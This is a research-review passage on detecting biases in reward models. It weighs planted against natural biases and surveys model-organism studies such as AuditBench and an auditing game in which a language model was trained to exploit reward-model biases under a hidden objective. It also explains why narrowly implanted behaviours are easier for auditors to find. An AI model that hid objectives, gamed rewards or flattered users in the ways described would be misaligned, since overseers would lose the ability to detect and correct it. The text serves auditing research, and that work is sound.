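Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces is as easy to describe as a preference for a fixed phrase, and a script can insert the spaces exactly, but the two preferences are otherwise quite different. Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces on political questions, then measured it on all 20 of their prompt topics, with 240 measurements per topic. The table shows eight of the results.

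| Prompt topic | Change in score from triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Affirming a belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness and identity | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| Interpreting a dream | −0.67 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Short scientific explanations | −2.34 |
| Drafting a workplace email | −3.68 |

The effect was clearly positive on 11 topics, clearly negative on 7 and indistinguishable from zero on 2. The unweighted average over the 20 topics was only +0.07. A diagnostic that pooled all the prompts would probably show no effect of spacing, although spacing changed the reward model's scores by more than 2 points on five topics.

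Wang and colleagues note that the preference tends to appear when the user wants conversational text. Stray spaces can break Python code, which would explain part of the reversal. But a short scientific explanation is also plain text, and the spaces lowered its score by 2.34 points. Someone who knew about the bias on one topic could not have predicted its sign on another.

This bias also seems to have a different origin. Triple spaces never appeared in the sampled answers. If they are as rare in the training data, the preference is probably an accident of how the network generalises to unfamiliar text, and counting features in the preference pairs would not have revealed it.

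With an ordinary score offset, the bonus is the same for every prompt, so a diagnostic loses nothing by testing on the wrong ones. To make the test harder, an experimenter can give the marker a separate bonus for each topic:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + α(t) · b(y),

where t is the topic of prompt x. The measured effects of triple spaces would be a realistic set of values for α(t). Relabelling can produce the same pattern. Among pairs of equal quality, the marked answer would win 91% of the time on conspiracy theories and 2.5% of the time on workplace emails.

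Ordinary preference data can also teach a reward model different preferences for different tasks. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in RewardBench 2, the label depended on markdown headers for answers to factual questions and on a teacher-like opening for answers to mathematics questions. In the part that tests whether an answer stays on topic, longer and more formatted answers tended to be the rejected ones.

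### Biases that overlap with useful signals

Fein and colleagues sorted natural biases by whether a simple correction inside the reward model removes them. They averaged the model's final internal activations separately for answers with a feature and answers without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. They then removed the part of each new answer's activations along this direction and computed the score from what was left.

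The correction worked for length, expressions of uncertainty and, in some models, the position of the correct option in a list, but not for agreement with the user. The table compares two of the five reward models. The length and agreement figures come from mathematics questions, and the uncertainty figures are averages over four sets of questions.

| Test | Skywork-Qwen-8B, before | After | Allen Institute model, before | After |
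|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a padded correct answer to a wrong one | 71.0% | 81.4% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Gives up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one | 25.2% | 22.3% | 75.6% | 88.7% |
| Gives up a wrong answer when the user suggests the correct one | 35.3% | 26.9% | 96.3% | 27.6% |

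For the Allen Institute model, the correction made harmful agreement more common and helpful agreement much less common. Agreement with the user is useful evidence when the user is right, so the network seems to represent it together with correctness. A diagnostic faces a similar difficulty, because changing how much an answer agrees with the user often changes its quality too.

A fifth bias also resisted simple correction and is much harder to describe. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probability it assigned to an answer than the other nine did, and correlated this difference with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with particular language models. A reward model can therefore favour answers that sound like a certain language model. No script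 can insert that property into an answer, and a discovery method that reports biases in words may not be able to describe it well.

Of the natural biases, the uncertainty bias is the most similar to a planted phrase. The researchers expressed uncertainty with a fixed opening, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", which the reward models penalised. One direction captured most of the effect. A planted opening phrase probably belongs in this easier group too, although nobody seems to have tested the correction on one. If so, success on planted phrases is weak evidence that a diagnostic can find sycophancy or a preference for one model's style.

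The group a bias falls into can depend on the reward model. For example, removing the length direction made no significant difference to Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues use the two groups to describe what their correction can and cannot fix.

An experimenter can make a planted marker predict quality in the training data by adding it mostly to the better answers, as Hahm and colleagues did with the word "AI". A diagnostic then has to separate the marker from quality. Such a marker still differs from sycophancy, where the feature itself is sometimes a good reason to prefer an answer.

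Some natural biases may not come from preference labels. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that ten leading open reward models differed significantly along several dimensions of human values. They attribute these differences to the underlying language models. Experimenters cannot imitate a bias with this origin by corrupting labels. Comparing the doctored model with a clean control does not reveal such biases either, because both start from the same language model and inherit the same ones.

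### Evidence from language models with implanted behaviours

Nobody appears to have measured whether diagnostics find planted biases in reward models more easily than natural ones. The closest evidence comes from model organisms, which are language models that researchers have trained to behave oddly. Unlike reward models, they write text instead of scoring it. The investigator has to work out which behaviour the researchers implanted.

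In one of these experiments, a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues taught a language model fictional beliefs about which features reward models favour, and trained it to exploit those supposed biases. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. Marks and colleagues did not plant the biases in a reward model, so the result is evidence about auditing language models and provides no recovery rate for a reward-model diagnostic.

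Anthropic later published a replication of this language model. Simple questioning did not reveal its objective. An autoencoder feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the supposed biases, but the researchers would have needed to run another game to tell whether the feature would have helped a team.

### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that implanted behaviours can be too easy to find, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and the others had learned to give harmful advice, to express a love of cats or to play a word-guessing game.

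The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They turned these averages into related words, and also added them to the model's activations while it wrote. Although the web texts were unrelated to the implanted behaviour, the results often revealed the topic of the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced words about cooking.

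An investigating agent running on GPT-5 identified the broad training objective in 91% of the models when it had this information and could ask the model five questions, and in 82% without asking any. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the objective in 39%, even with 50 questions. Under a stricter standard that required specific details, the informed agent with five questions succeeded in 30% and the best chatting agent in 1%.

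Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the network can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. When the researchers removed the trace, the models predicted their special training data less well, and two of the three tested predicted ordinary text better. The traces also shrank when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten special ones made a clear difference, and with equal amounts the agents no longer identified the objective on average. Mixing sometimes weakened the implanted beliefs too. Broad training on ordinary conversations left few traces or none.

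For reward models, this warning applies mainly to diagnostics that use the network's activations. RATE and regression on scores use only the answers and their scores, so such a trace cannot help them. The risk also depends on the size of the planted dataset. If an experimenter trains on a few thousand pairs that all use one template, the reward model may represent that template everywhere. Liu and colleagues trained their model much less narrowly, spreading their phrase through a large ordinary dataset.

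### The same behaviour from different training

A diagnostic's success may depend on how researchers implanted the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) with 61 language models of about 1 billion parameters each. They implanted three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

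The researchers used seven training methods. Six added the behaviour after ordinary training, using preference pairs, example conversations or documents that described it indirectly, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh put altered preference pairs into the original training data, where they made up less than 2.5% of the total. Within each family, the researchers adjusted the training so that nearly all models showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the seventh method's. The strength of the behaviour therefore could not explain most of the differences in how easy it was to find.

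They then tried four techniques that read activations. The results varied widely, and the ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the technique and the original model, but models from the seventh method were often among the hardest to interpret. Another 96 models, which had learned the behaviour by imitating a doctored model's conversations, were generally harder still. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they found that adding unrelated data did not consistently make the behaviour harder to find.

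The seventh method is the best guide for reward models because it also alters a small share of a large preference dataset. Its results suggest that tests with separately added behaviours are often too easy. The researchers considered flipping labels but made their altered pairs by rewriting, adding or generating answers, so their results do not show whether a preference planted by relabelling is easier or harder to find.

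*How to train your model organism* (October 2026) checks two released collections of models for naturalness. It trains new versions of 80 language models from one collection, Pando, on preference pairs. These models follow known decision rules. The original versions scored only 85.7% as high as the base model on a test of chat quality, and 46.7% as high on the naturalness of their written reasoning. Training on preferences significantly improved both scores.

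It also examines 19 models from the collection of Szablewski and colleagues. Training on documents made the models' activations unnatural, while training on conversations mixed with other chat data reduced chat quality and made the reasoning less natural. In both collections, measures of naturalness correlated with how well interpretability tools recovered the implanted behaviour. A tool's score therefore partly reflects how the model was trained, although a correlation alone does not show which side effect affects the score.

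### Damage and leaked training data

Implanting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that help an investigator. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, compares models from three released collections with their original versions. Most did well on a standard test of knowledge, but nearly all became less consistent in their preferences, and many became worse at following instructions.

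Some models also repeated their training data. The team sampled 18,584 completions from versions of the AuditBench models that had learned from invented documents, and 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or laboratory in those documents. In a sample of 300 of these completions, 41% brought up this material when the prompt was unrelated to it, and about half of those described the implanted behaviour as if it were a known fact. By these figures, about 3% of all completions revealed the behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt.

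Readers disputed how serious the damage was. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had trained these models without reasoning, which probably explained their broken reasoning, and had used different models for its main results. Another reader argued that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow instructions less exactly. That seems a fair objection to the word "fried", but it does not explain the leaks.

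A reward model cannot leak its training documents in this way because it doesn't generate text. Its overall performance can still degrade, which is another reason to check its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

Arcadia Alignment also distinguishes severe test cases, which show whether a remedy works under the worst conditions, from realistic ones, which show how a problem looks when it arises by itself. A strong planted phrase is a good severe case for testing a remedy, but making the bias more severe usually makes a diagnostic's test easier to pass.

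### AuditBench's results by training method

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from example conversations. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then submitted ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

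Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations. The two groups also differed in a later stage of training, so not all of the gap is due to the documents. Among models with the same later training, tools that read activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but left it at about 34% on conversation-trained models. Whether a developer found these tools useful would therefore have depended on which kind of model they tested.

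The best tool had the model continue raw text from many different beginnings. It succeeded 58.0% of the time overall. It worked best on models trained on raw documents, where its format matched the training data, and succeeded there more than 80% of the time. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all their models narrowly, which may make them easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely. They also did not remove the base model's existing quirks, so an agent could get no credit for reporting a real problem that nobody had implanted. But the scoring is generous because an agent gets ten guesses and can make nine wrong ones without penalty, so the success rates are closer to recovery rates than to precision.

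Together, these studies make it likely that many tests on implanted behaviours are too easy, especially for methods that read activations. How much too easy is unclear, because no one knows how hard a comparable natural behaviour would be to find. It is even less clear for reward models.

### What an easy test can establish

If natural biases are harder to find than planted ones, testing a diagnostic on planted biases can show that it is weak but not that it is strong. A diagnostic that recovers 30% of planted biases will recover fewer than 30% of natural ones, so a developer should not rely on it. One that recovers 95% of planted biases could recover anywhere from 0 to 95% of natural ones. This is why it is useful to know that the heat maps missed a planted blur even when the researchers knew where to look.

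The argument assumes that the planted bias is easier to find, which depends on the diagnostic. A method that inserts or deletes text can find a fixed phrase about as easily as any bias. But an autoencoder trained on embeddings of whole answers may be more likely to miss a short phrase than list formatting, and a language model that proposes biases in words can guess length but not an arbitrary phrase. Either of these methods could miss a planted phrase and still find a common natural bias. One marker is therefore not enough to establish a limit, and a good test would include a phrase, a format and a diffuse property such as tone.

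In AuditBench, a tool's usefulness depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. A diagnostic that outperforms another on planted phrases may therefore not outperform it on sycophancy.

### Making planted biases more realistic

Researchers have already tried parts of the most obvious improvements, but mostly for other purposes or on other kinds of model.

| Improvement | What researchers have tried |
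|---|---|
| Mix planted pairs into full training data | Liu and colleagues did this with a reward model to test a remedy; Szablewski and colleagues did it with language models to test diagnostics |
| Use weak markers | Wang and colleagues used weak score offsets, but tested only the proposal step |
| Make the marker depend on the prompt | *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines a trigger that acts only when it is in the prompt; a preference that varies by topic seems untried |
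| Add known natural biases as a second test set | Ravuru and Srivastava did this with text classifiers; Wang and colleagues checked their measurements on known formatting biases in a reward model |

Mixing is the easiest of these. An experimenter would train the reward model once on the full preference dataset, with the planted pairs spread throughout, instead of adding a short second round of training on planted pairs alone. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns the intended behaviour. For a reward model, the experimenter would check this by remeasuring the effect of inserting the marker after each change in the mixture.

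Weak and topic-dependent markers need larger evaluation sets. With 240 measurements per topic, the 95% margins of error for triple spaces ranged from 0.22 to 0.45 points. The same precision on 20 topics takes 4,800 measurements, which is feasible if a script makes the edits. The experimenter should also decide in advance what counts as success. The preference for triple spaces reverses on a third of the topics, so a diagnostic that outputs only "favours triple spaces" has found just part of it.

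Experimenters can also test diagnostics on known natural biases. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale, measuring seven formatting features on a broad mixture of prompts. Their reward model favoured only bold text, which roughly matched earlier work on another reward model. The penalty for sounding unsure would be a good addition. Fein and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of five reward models by between 9.4 and 30.6 percentage points. A script can insert the exact opening they used, so an experimenter could measure the bias's exact effect and compare a diagnostic's estimate with it.

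A test set of known natural biases contains only those that a person or method has already found, so it probably has too many that are easy to find. An experimenter can plant a bias that no existing method has found.
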